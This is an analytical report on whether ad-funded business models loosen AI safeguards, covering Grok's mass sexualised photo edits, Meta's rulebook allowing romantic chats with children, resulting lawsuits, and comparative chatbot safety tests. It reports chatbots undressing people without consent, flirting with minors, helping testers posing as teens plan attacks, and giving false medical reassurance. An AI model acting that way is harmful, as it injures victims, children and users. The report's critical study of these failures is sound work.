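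xAI also changed what Grok learned from. It had originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material, so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. By summer 2025 that rule had changed, according to two people. One of them, who worked on the image generator, heard that labelling AI-made nudes was now fine. This person often came across requests to undress someone in a picture, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. Another employee said that the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. Nobody outside the company could have seen these changes in any published rule.

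For most of the year, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so we can't infer from its size how many people worked on image abuse. A small group of senior leaders handled other important safety duties, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

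Cost probably doesn't explain why xAI had so few safety staff. The SpaceX unit that now holds the company spent $12.7 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), and a few dozen more salaries would have added very little to its spending.

X's own safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, which might break the law. Users also complained publicly, and one post in June 2025 drew more than 27 million views, about six months before X and xAI made image editing available to everyone. X looked for child abuse images mainly by comparing pictures with a database of known ones, and a newly generated picture wouldn't match anything in it. Staff with concerns also had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact.

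### Eleven days in which Grok edited photos for anyone

X launched the editing feature on December 29, 2025. Anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photo, and Grok posted the result publicly. Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

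The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online abuse, separately estimated how many of these pictures were sexualised.

| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | Random sample of 20,000 |
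| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used AI to help sort its sample. It found 12,995 sexualised images in that sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and applied their share of the sample to everything Grok had posted to estimate the total.

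CCDH identified 101 of the sampled images as sexualised pictures of children, which scales up to about 23,000, or one every 41 seconds. Because that estimate rests on only 101 images, the true number could be from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 due to sampling error alone. Mistakes in judging age from a picture would add to the uncertainty.

CCDH defined "sexualised" broadly enough to include people in underwear or swimsuits. CCDH also didn't examine users' prompts or the original photos, or try to establish consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. So the 3 million figure isn't a count of nude images or of victims. Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". That could be true even if CCDH's estimate is right, because a sexualised picture of a child needn't show nudity.

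Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. But the Times reached a figure of the same order of magnitude using its own data and a narrower definition, so the evidence for the episode's scale doesn't rest on CCDH alone.

Some of the women in the pictures were well known, and others seemed to be ordinary users of X. Some images put them in sexual poses or made them look covered in fluid. One woman found a sexualised picture of herself and wrote, "Immediately delete this." On January 15, a week after the period CCDH studied, 29 of the 101 images of children it had found were still public on X, according to Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine.

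The economic models of moderation leave out victims who don't use the service that harms them. In Grok's case, many of the victims did use X, and X risked losing them, but that risk evidently wasn't enough to make it act in the first week.

### Downloads and record engagement

The episode coincided with a sharp rise in Grok's popularity. Average daily downloads of its app were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same period of December, according to figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower that Siddiqui and colleagues cite. The app rose into the top ten of Apple's ranking of free apps, where it had been dozens of places below ChatGPT. On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history.

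Neither figure isolates the effect of the images. Bier didn't mention the images, and other events may have drawn people to X that week. Some people probably downloaded Grok because it was in the news, and Musk was also promoting a new model. Part of the rise may have come from X's restrictions, because the Grok app still accepted sexual requests after X began limiting them.

Many of the newcomers seem to have stayed, or others replaced them. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) reports that SpaceX's share-sale filing listed about 89 million monthly users of Grok's AI features at the end of 2025 and 117 million on March 31, a 31% rise in three months. X had restricted the public image tool for most of that time, so continued access to it can't account for all of the growth.

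### Limits that left gaps

X first responded on January 8 or 9 by restricting image generation on the platform to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On January 14, X said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account on X was ignoring most requests for bikinis but still dressing women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits also didn't cover Grok's app or website, which continued to make sexual content in private. X had said xAI would block such pictures of real people in the app wherever they were illegal, but the Post found that users in the United States could still make them with it.

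Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article appeared in October but doesn't date Reuters' tests, so they are poor evidence of how Grok behaved that month.

X and xAI thus acted first, and most firmly, where the images were public. Concern about brands and regulators would explain this, but concern for victims might too, because public posting spread the images and let strangers use them to harass people.

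xAI also advertised new safety jobs after the scandal, including one for an engineer to build software that detects abuse and threats to child safety.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12, and the European Commission and California's attorney general had begun their own by early February.

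MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) explains that Ofcom is investigating X but not xAI because the Online Safety Act limits its power over images that people make with standalone chatbots. Ofcom is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading on the network. A company can therefore put risky image-making largely outside this law by moving it from a social network to a separate app.

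On October 14 Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that unverified accounts could see pornography on X in certain circumstances, but this fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X had fixed it. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom hadn't yet accused X of breaking the law. It promised another update before the end of the year. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In the most serious continuing cases, it can also ask a court to make advertisers withdraw from a platform.

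The European case was still undecided on December 3, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok, though X had built it into the network. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission disagrees, platforms could avoid assessing a risky tool by calling it a separate service.

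French prosecutors searched X's Paris office in February and opened a criminal investigation of Musk and X in May, as Davies (2026) reports in *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France*. The investigation covers the sexual deepfakes and child abuse images, as well as disinformation and the denial of crimes.

On November 23, Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits under consumer protection law against SpaceX, X and the AI company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia says the companies misled people about their safeguards. It wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, the return of any gains and a court order against further violations.

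Virginia's complaint quotes Grok's published system prompt, which told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" didn't necessarily mean someone was underage. According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), the complaint also says that limiting the tool to subscribers didn't stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable".

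The company replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that the company has brought at least three federal lawsuits against users it accuses of making such images. The company also says it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". Its defence puts the responsibility on individual users, while the states argue that the company designed a product that made the abuse easy. No court has ruled on the states' claims.

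### Engagement and growth as motives

The engagement hypothesis explains the companions well. Their instructions were to keep people talking, as a manager seeking more "user active seconds" would want. The Post verified the written instructions, so this part of the case doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

The link between the metric and the wider loosening is less certain. Only two people described the metric, and outsiders don't know whether xAI changed any particular rule to raise it. Staff received the waiver about sexual content weeks before Musk left government, and the Post's sources describe him championing the metric after he left, so xAI may already have decided to allow more sexual material by then.

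The metric also doesn't explain the image tool well, since asking for an edited photo takes only a moment. Growth is a better explanation. xAI started in 2023, years behind its main rivals, and Grok's low place in the app rankings bothered Musk, who claimed that the major players were colluding against it. X gave the tool to everyone, and as criticism mounted, Musk boasted about rising use and Grok's place at the top of the App Store in several countries. His boasts show that he counted growth as success even while the harm was public, though they don't prove that X launched the tool to achieve it.

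Virginia makes the same argument in its lawsuit, alleging that the companies removed safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of people. But the complaint relies heavily on press investigations, so for now it adds little independent evidence about motive.

### What advertising can explain

X could have profited from the images through ads, because Grok published them in an ad-funded feed. But the Post's sources described nothing about ad sales, and X's ad revenue fell in the quarter when Bier announced record engagement.

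MediaPost reported that X earned $343 million from ads in the first quarter of 2026, about a fifth less than a year earlier based on SpaceX's half-year totals. SpaceX blamed the switch to new advertising software, and MediaPost's report doesn't link the decline to Grok. Some brands may have left because of Grok's images, but the revenue figures don't show how much of the decline, if any, came from that rather than from the software problems.

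The fall suggests that the images were at best a poor way to earn ad money, but it doesn't rule out an advertising motive, because a company can misjudge how its customers will react. X also had less to lose than most platforms because it had already lost many of the advertisers who cared about its content. The brand-safety effect was therefore probably weak at X before Grok began editing photos.

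### Subscriptions, the owner and the stock market

*xAI burned $6.4B last year* attributes $365 million of the AI unit's 2025 revenue growth to subscriptions and $116 million to advertising. Restricting the image tool to subscribers gave people who wanted it a reason to subscribe. But X began charging for the tool only after the backlash, which is some evidence that it didn't build the tool mainly to sell subscriptions, though companies often release software for free and charge for it later. The restriction also sharply reduced the number of images, so it worked at least partly as a safeguard.

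Musk's own views are another possible explanation for the looser rules. xAI marketed Grok from the outset as willing to answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", well before it counted active seconds. Musk has described rival chatbots as "woke". The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk and is in a custody dispute with him, told the Post that he would message engineers asking them to make Grok more "based", slang for unapologetic about causing offence. Musk also said that Grok's operating principle is to obey the laws of each country or state. If he thinks the law should be the only limit, he has a reason to loosen safeguards regardless of revenue.

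A dislike of censorship explains rude jokes and erotic fiction better than it explains photos altered without the subjects' consent, since X itself says it has no tolerance for non-consensual nudity. That dislike could still have contributed indirectly by making xAI slow to build filters and inclined to discount its staff's warnings.

In March, French prosecutors told US authorities that Musk might have deliberately stirred up the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before their planned stock-market listing as part of SpaceX. Le Monde reported that the prosecutors regard several of Musk's posts as encouraging people to make deepfakes, according to CP24's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (2026). Musk had earlier called the French investigation a "political attack".

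A company about to sell shares benefits from showing investors more users, and SpaceX's filing included Grok's growth. But someone who found the pictures funny and liked the attention could equally have written the posts. To support the prosecutors' theory, investigators would need evidence of planning, such as messages from December that connect the image tool to the listing.

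## Meta AI: companion chatbots and the rules for minors

Grok's owner could draw on subscribers and investors as well as X's advertisers, but Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising, according to Neowin's *Meta will soon start using your chats with its AI*. Its chatbots are therefore the clearest case of a generative tool inside an advertising business. Besides the Meta AI assistant, the company offers AI characters, which have personalities and can play a friend or a romantic partner. Most of the dispute about minors concerns these characters.

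### How a chat with Meta AI can earn money

Meta can make money from a chat with Meta AI by keeping the person in a feed that carries ads and by learning what they might buy. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that, starting on December 16, it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see. More than a billion people were using Meta AI every month. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots.

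Meta said it doesn't show ads based on conversations about some subjects, including health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and trade union membership. As worded, that promise covers ads but not recommended posts. Chats on WhatsApp don't affect a person's other Meta accounts unless they have linked the accounts. Meta introduced the change in "most regions" and didn't name the exceptions in its announcement. Nusca (2025) reported in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* that users can adjust their ad preferences but can't opt out of having their AI chats used this way.

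*Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Instagram's revised privacy policy also lets Meta use information from its other services to personalise features, content and ads inside its AI products. The policy covers what other people tell the AI about a user as well.

Some chats are worth more to Meta than others. Suppose, in an invented example, that someone asks Meta AI ten questions about hiking boots, and each answer costs 0.3 cents to compute. Over the next week, boot sellers pay 50% more than other advertisers would have paid for 20 of the ads this person sees on Facebook. At Facebook's 2022 US price of $6.72 per thousand views, the chat brings Meta an extra 6.7 cents in ad revenue and costs 3 cents to compute.

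An hour of romantic role-play could lose Meta money. Generating a hundred answers would cost 30 cents, and Meta would learn little from the conversation about what the user wants to buy. If the user would otherwise have scrolled past 60 ads, Meta would also lose about 40 cents in advertising revenue. The role-play would be profitable only if it brought the user back often enough to see more ads later, or if Meta found another way to charge for it.

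### The Content Risk Standards

In August 2025, Reuters described an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story, the rules also let a chatbot praise a child's attractiveness but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. One example of an acceptable reply involved an eight-year-old, although Meta doesn't allow children that young on its platforms.

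The rulebook defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products, so it affected training, the deepest layer of safeguard. A grader following it could approve a reply in which a chatbot flirted with a child, and training would then not discourage similar replies. According to the rulebook, acceptable replies weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Meta was therefore declining to train its chatbots not to flirt with children, though it wasn't instructing them to do so.

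According to the rulebook, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on romance with children, and its spokesperson, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Stone said those policies prohibited content that sexualises children, but admitted that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. Another representative told Engadget that the passages were hypothetical examples rather than policy (*Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*).

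Senior staff may have approved a very long document without reading every example. But the explanation that these were only examples is weak, because graders rely on examples to decide where a general rule applies. Senator Ed Markey wrote to Meta that including the passage was "inexplicable" even if it was an error, and urged the company to keep minors off its chatbots.

The problem also appeared in the chatbots' actual behavior. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users of all ages, and that some of the characters were underage. The campaign group ParentsTogether Action reported that when it posed as a 14-year-old, Meta AI encouraged the fictional teenager to pursue a relationship with an adult.

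The document also contained loose rules that had little to do with companionship. It allowed Meta AI to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to make up a story about a living person if it added a disclaimer. Stone said Meta hadn't revised these passages. The rules were stricter about sexualised pictures of celebrities. They required the system to refuse requests for naked pictures of Taylor Swift, and suggested answering one request for a topless picture with an image of her holding an enormous fish.

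### What safety staff wanted and what Zuckerberg decided

The rulebook did not show how Meta had decided what to allow. More evidence came on January 26, 2026, when internal emails and messages became public in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes these documents, which date mostly from early 2024, when Meta was releasing its companions.

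In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters under the age of 18. Sinha didn't think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors."

Mark Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with them on that point. In a February message, an employee whose name is redacted in the filing reported that Zuckerberg wanted to stop adults from using underage characters for romance and to block sexually explicit conversations with "at least younger teens".

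On other points, according to the summary of a February 20 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. The summary also recorded his view that Meta should frame its position around "general principles of choice and non-censorship".

In March, one employee wrote to another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Their messages also referred to work on romantic chatbots that Meta would allow minors to use.

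Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for," he asked in an email, and predicted a public backlash.

Stone accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking documents" and said that even those documents showed Zuckerberg ordering that explicit AIs not be available to younger users. Stone described that order accurately. The "racier" conversations in the meeting summary were also for adults, so the summary isn't evidence that Zuckerberg wanted sexual chats with children.

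But Stone's reply leaves out the two decisions that mattered most for teenagers. Meta's ban on explicit talk with younger teens still allowed romance with 16-year-olds, and the company gave parents no way to switch the chatbots off. These decisions also made the ban harder to enforce, because it depended on romantic characters stopping at the right point in every conversation. Blocking access would protect teenagers even when a character failed to stop.

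All of this evidence about Zuckerberg is second-hand, because the state's filing contained no messages from him. The employee who blamed a "Mark decision" was repeating what other managers had said. Those managers may have exaggerated Zuckerberg's view to win an argument, although Meta's published reply didn't deny that he had rejected the controls.

### The trial and the order on chatbots

New Mexico had sued in December 2023, before Meta released the companions, and its case was mainly about Facebook and Instagram. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) lists the main accusations, none of which mentions chatbots: that Meta made false claims about safety, used algorithms that led children towards predators, had weak age checks and designed its platforms to be addictive.

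The first part of the trial ran from February 2 to March 24, 2026. The jury found that Meta had misled young users about the safety of its platforms. It counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The verdict doesn't settle whether Meta's chatbot rules were lawful.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second part of the case without a jury in May and ruled on August 6 that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the community as a whole. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, includes a finding about Meta's chatbots. The finding draws on an expert in online child exploitation, who testified about how adults and teenagers can use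 the chatbots for sexualised interactions.

KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that the order requires Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having "romantic or sexualized interactions" with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss sexual contact with a child. The first requirement goes further than Zuckerberg's reported limit in 2024 because it covers romance as well as explicit talk and also protects older teenagers.

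The decree lasts five years but applies only in New Mexico. It sets no deadline for introducing the changes, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), and Meta said it would appeal. The two payments total $942 million, which is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion, as reported in the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

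Judge Biedscheid left Meta's main source of income largely alone. He refused the state's request to make Meta redesign the recommendation algorithms that carry its ads, PPC Land reports. He reasoned that rivals use the same features, so restricting only Meta's would put the company at a disadvantage. Banning chatbot romance with minors costs Meta much less because it removes one use of one product, whereas a different feed could change how many ads every user sees.

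Meta's $18 billion settlement with the states followed on August 26. According to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), the company will pay in instalments over ten years. Facebook and Instagram will limit teenagers to two hours a day unless a parent agrees to more, and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. The protections Meta listed concern feeds, notifications, age checks and contact with strangers, with no mention of AI chatbots. Messaging is exempt from the time limits, so chats with AI companions could also be exempt if Meta treats them as messages.

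### Parental controls and the pause for teenagers

Meta had begun to tighten its chatbot rules before the trial. In October 2025, it promised controls that would let parents turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see what subjects their children discussed. *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that parents would not be able to turn off the main Meta AI assistant. Meta also said its AI would follow standards for teenagers modelled on the PG-13 film rating. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said Meta was trying to head off legislation and reassure parents.

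In January 2026, days before the New Mexico documents became public, Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI characters until a version with parental controls was ready. It is unclear whether teenagers have since regained access.

Meta has added other tools for parents since then. In July it said it would alert them if their teenager's AI chats suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents*, 2026). In October it extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app, where parents can see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the tools are available worldwide and also let parents restrict use.

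Showing parents only the topics of a teenager's chats protects the teenager's privacy, but parents must then rely on Meta's labels. A parent who sees "relationships" can't tell whether the teenager asked a question about a friend or spent an hour flirting with a character. These controls also help only the families that use them, while suspending access protected every teenager whose age Meta had correctly identified.

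The timing suggests that publicity and legal risk did more than advertisers to tighten the rules. Meta removed the passages on children after a reporter asked questions, and it suspended access to the characters shortly before a trial. Advertisers had little reason to complain about private chats that didn't display their brands.

### What the documents reveal about motive

The evidence points to several motives, and some of it is much more direct than the rest.

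| Evidence | Motive it suggests | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| The rulebook reflected an "emphasis on boosting engagement" | Engagement | Current and former employees, speaking to Reuters |
| Zuckerberg complained that safety limits had made the chatbots boring | Engagement | Two people, speaking to Reuters |
| Zuckerberg scolded managers for releasing companions too cautiously | Growth | The same two people |
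| Zuckerberg wanted to stress "choice and non-censorship" | Dislike of restrictions, or public relations | A written summary of a meeting |
| Meta won't put children's safety ahead of "engagement, advertising revenue, and profit" | Advertising, among others | Torrez, who was suing Meta |

Common Dreams relays the first three items from Reuters' August 2025 investigation. They support the engagement hypothesis fairly well, because people who worked on the products linked the loose rules to a desire to get people to use them more. But these sources were unnamed, and Meta declined to comment on what Zuckerberg had told managers.

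The court's findings show that engagement already guided other Meta products for teenagers. In a May 2020 presentation, staff showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and therefore to less time spent. In a June 2023 presentation, researchers wrote that the ranking of teenagers' feeds was "especially driven by engagement terms". These documents concern social media features, so they make an engagement motive for the companion chatbots more plausible but don't prove it.

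The complaint about caution fits the growth hypothesis better, since Zuckerberg wanted the companions released sooner. Meta also worries about losing teenagers to rivals. When it announced the settlement with the states, it argued that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". About $5.3 billion of the payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and paying matching amounts. Meta's argument was about social media, but if Meta believes that teenagers switch apps to avoid restrictions, it has the same reason not to be the only company with a strict chatbot.

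Zuckerberg may have sincerely believed in "choice and non-censorship". That would explain why the rulebook allowed chatbots to write a racist paragraph on request, since doing so probably does little to keep people chatting. But the meeting summary presents the phrase as a way to frame the "narrative", so it may describe how he wanted to defend the decision rather than why he made it.

Only Torrez's statement mentions advertising revenue. He made it during an argument in April, after Meta had warned that it might withdraw its apps from New Mexico if the state's demands proved unworkable (Fortune, 2026). It is an opponent's accusation about Meta's conduct in general. None of the internal messages that Reuters quoted links a decision about chatbot safeguards to advertising.

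That absence is informative because the state chose which messages to file and had good reason to include one about ad money. Meta's staff have also put such reasons in writing elsewhere. In the documents on scam ads, an employee explained that Meta wouldn't punish certain agencies because of "the revenue impact". Still, the lawsuit was about child safety, so the state may not have asked for the companions' financial plans.

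The timing also makes a direct advertising motive less likely. Meta began using AI chats to choose ads in December 2025, nearly two years after it made the disputed decisions in early 2024. It could have planned this from the start, but romantic role-play would still have been a poor source of data for advertisers, and Meta could not have used some of it because it excludes health and sexual orientation from ad targeting.

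Advertising may have mattered indirectly. Meta has spent years turning attention into ad revenue, so Zuckerberg's wish for a less boring chatbot could reflect that business even if he didn't mention ads. Ad income also let Meta offer companions free to a huge audience without first showing that they would cover their costs. But De Freitas and colleagues found clingy behaviour in companion apps that carried no ads, so a company funded by subscriptions might have made the same choices. Meta's launch tests could help show whether advertising made a difference, if they recorded whether people who talked to companions went on to see more ads and whether managers used that figure when they set the rules.

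## Whether the revenue model predicts looser safeguards

Finding out whether ad-funded products generally have looser safeguards requires comparing Grok and Meta AI with products that earn money in other ways.

### Written rules on social networks

The broadest comparison available covers social networks rather than AI. To test their model of moderation, Liu and colleagues took a marketing site's list of 103 platforms and dropped messaging apps, platforms that don't publish in English, and any whose policy or main revenue source they couldn't establish. That left 67. At least five paid graders read each platform's policy and noted which of nine kinds of content it removes, such as nudity, threats, spam and misleading information.

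Only two of the 67 platforms didn't moderate at all, and both relied on subscriptions. Among the other 65, ad-funded platforms banned an average of 7.8 of the nine categories of content, compared with 8.5 for subscription platforms, if a ban counts whenever at least half the graders saw one. When Liu and colleagues instead used the share of graders who saw each ban, the gap shrank to about a quarter of a category, which could easily be chance.

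Both findings match the theory, in which an ad-funded platform is more likely to moderate but less strict when it does, but they support it only weakly. The paper's standard errors imply that about 33 of the 67 platforms relied on subscriptions. If two platforms had given up moderation for reasons unrelated to revenue, there would be about a 24% chance that both relied on subscriptions. The comparison also doesn't adjust for a platform's size, age or audience.

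A count of banned categories is also a rough measure of strictness, because it gives a ban on self-promotion the same weight as a ban on threats and doesn't measure whether a platform enforces its policy.

### Ten chatbots and the same violent requests

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN tested ten chatbots on the same 18 scenarios. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks such as school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%.

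Chatbots inside ad-funded networks were among both the most permissive and the strictest. Meta AI helped in 97% of responses, while Snapchat's My AI was one of only two chatbots that refused most of the time. Gizmodo describes My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT. If so, My AI was stricter than the product it was based on, since ChatGPT offered a tester maps of a school campus.

Chatbots that relied mainly on subscriptions varied just as much. Claude discouraged the would-be attacker in 76% of responses, while the search tool Perplexity helped every time. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases and once told a tester to "use a gun" on a health insurance executive. Character.AI and Replika, another subscription companion app, had also used manipulative goodbyes in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues. Ads in the product can't have caused the gap between Claude and ChatGPT, because neither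 carried any at the time.

The test covers one kind of harm, and a chatbot that refuses to help with a shooting may still flatter its users or produce sexual images. Gizmodo judged the test limited in scope and statistical rigour. Meta has since said it took steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI have released newer models.

Google's AI search summaries are the most prominent ad-funded AI product without a scandal like Grok's. Maier and colleagues note that Google extended ads to the desktop version in May 2025. The CCDH test covered Gemini, Google's separate chatbot, so it doesn't show how strict the summaries are. Google may also lose less revenue by being strict in its summaries than a chatbot company would. A chatbot that refuses has nothing else to offer, but a search user who gets no summary still gets ordinary links, which can carry ads.

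*The Missing Red Line* (2026) put several models under the same increasing pressure to serve a business's interests, using scenarios in fields such as healthcare and finance. Harmful compliance rose with the pressure, and most models were no more careful when the stakes were higher. When a user on blood thinners asked about a supplement, Grok 4.1 falsely said there were no known interactions and discouraged the user from consulting a doctor. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model tested that had no catastrophic failure. Commercial aims can weaken a safeguard, but how much depends heavily on the model. The experiment doesn't show whether a developer's own source of revenue has the same effect.

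### What safety grades show

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades whole companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the index's summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 3. Their letter grades convert to points, with a C worth 2 and an F worth 0.

Google, Meta and xAI, the three companies with large advertising businesses behind their AI, had an average overall score of 1.33, compared with 1.25 for the other six. Anthropic came first with 2.66, and Mistral, which doesn't depend on ads, came last with 0.33.

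The "Current Harms" grades are a closer measure of content safeguards. They draw on four sets of safety benchmarks, but also on privacy, watermarking, military use and how companies respond to incidents.

| Company | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | C |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | C− |
| Meta, DeepSeek | D− |
| xAI, Mistral | F |

Here the three companies with ad businesses average 0.9 points and the other six about 1.5. The advertising hypothesis predicts a gap in this direction, but about 30% of all possible groups of three from this list would average as low or lower. The grouping is also debatable, because Alibaba sells ads on its shopping sites.

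These grades depend on what companies disclose and on how each expert weighs the indicators. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", because benchmarks leave out much of what happens to real users.

Rankings also changed without a matching change in revenue sources. Meta, DeepSeek and xAI received some of the lowest grades in the winter 2025 edition (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). By the summer, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, though it still earned almost all its revenue from ads.

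Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Companies with and without advertisers backed away from their pledges, so competition explains the change better than ad revenue does. But these pledges concern dangerous capabilities, and a company could break them without changing what its chatbot refuses.

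### OpenAI before and after ads

OpenAI is a useful case because ads arrived partway through its history, in February 2026. Several signs of looser safeguards came earlier.

CCDH tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, with prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. According to its slides, published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), 53% of GPT-5's responses contained harmful content, compared with 43% for GPT-4. The share that encouraged a follow-up rose from 9% to 99%. OpenAI had introduced "safe completions", in which the model tries to give a safe partial answer to risky prompts that older models would refuse. That may explain some of the extra harmful content, but not why the model encouraged follow-ups more often. The increase in follow-ups fits the engagement hypothesis, although an offer of further help can also be useful.

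In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults. The company was already under scrutiny over its chatbot's effects on users (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). Altman defended the plan by saying that OpenAI wasn't the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

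OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it in March 2026, about six weeks after ads began. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the reversal to pushback from those three groups. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it first wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

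OpenAI also tightened its rules for teenagers that August. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the company would try to enrol young users automatically. The new version restricts material on self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) argues that by doing this OpenAI has admitted it could make the adult version safer too, and that it chooses not to because harm is profitable. But some of these limits would also block legitimate requests from adults, so OpenAI could have reasons other than profit for not applying them to everyone.

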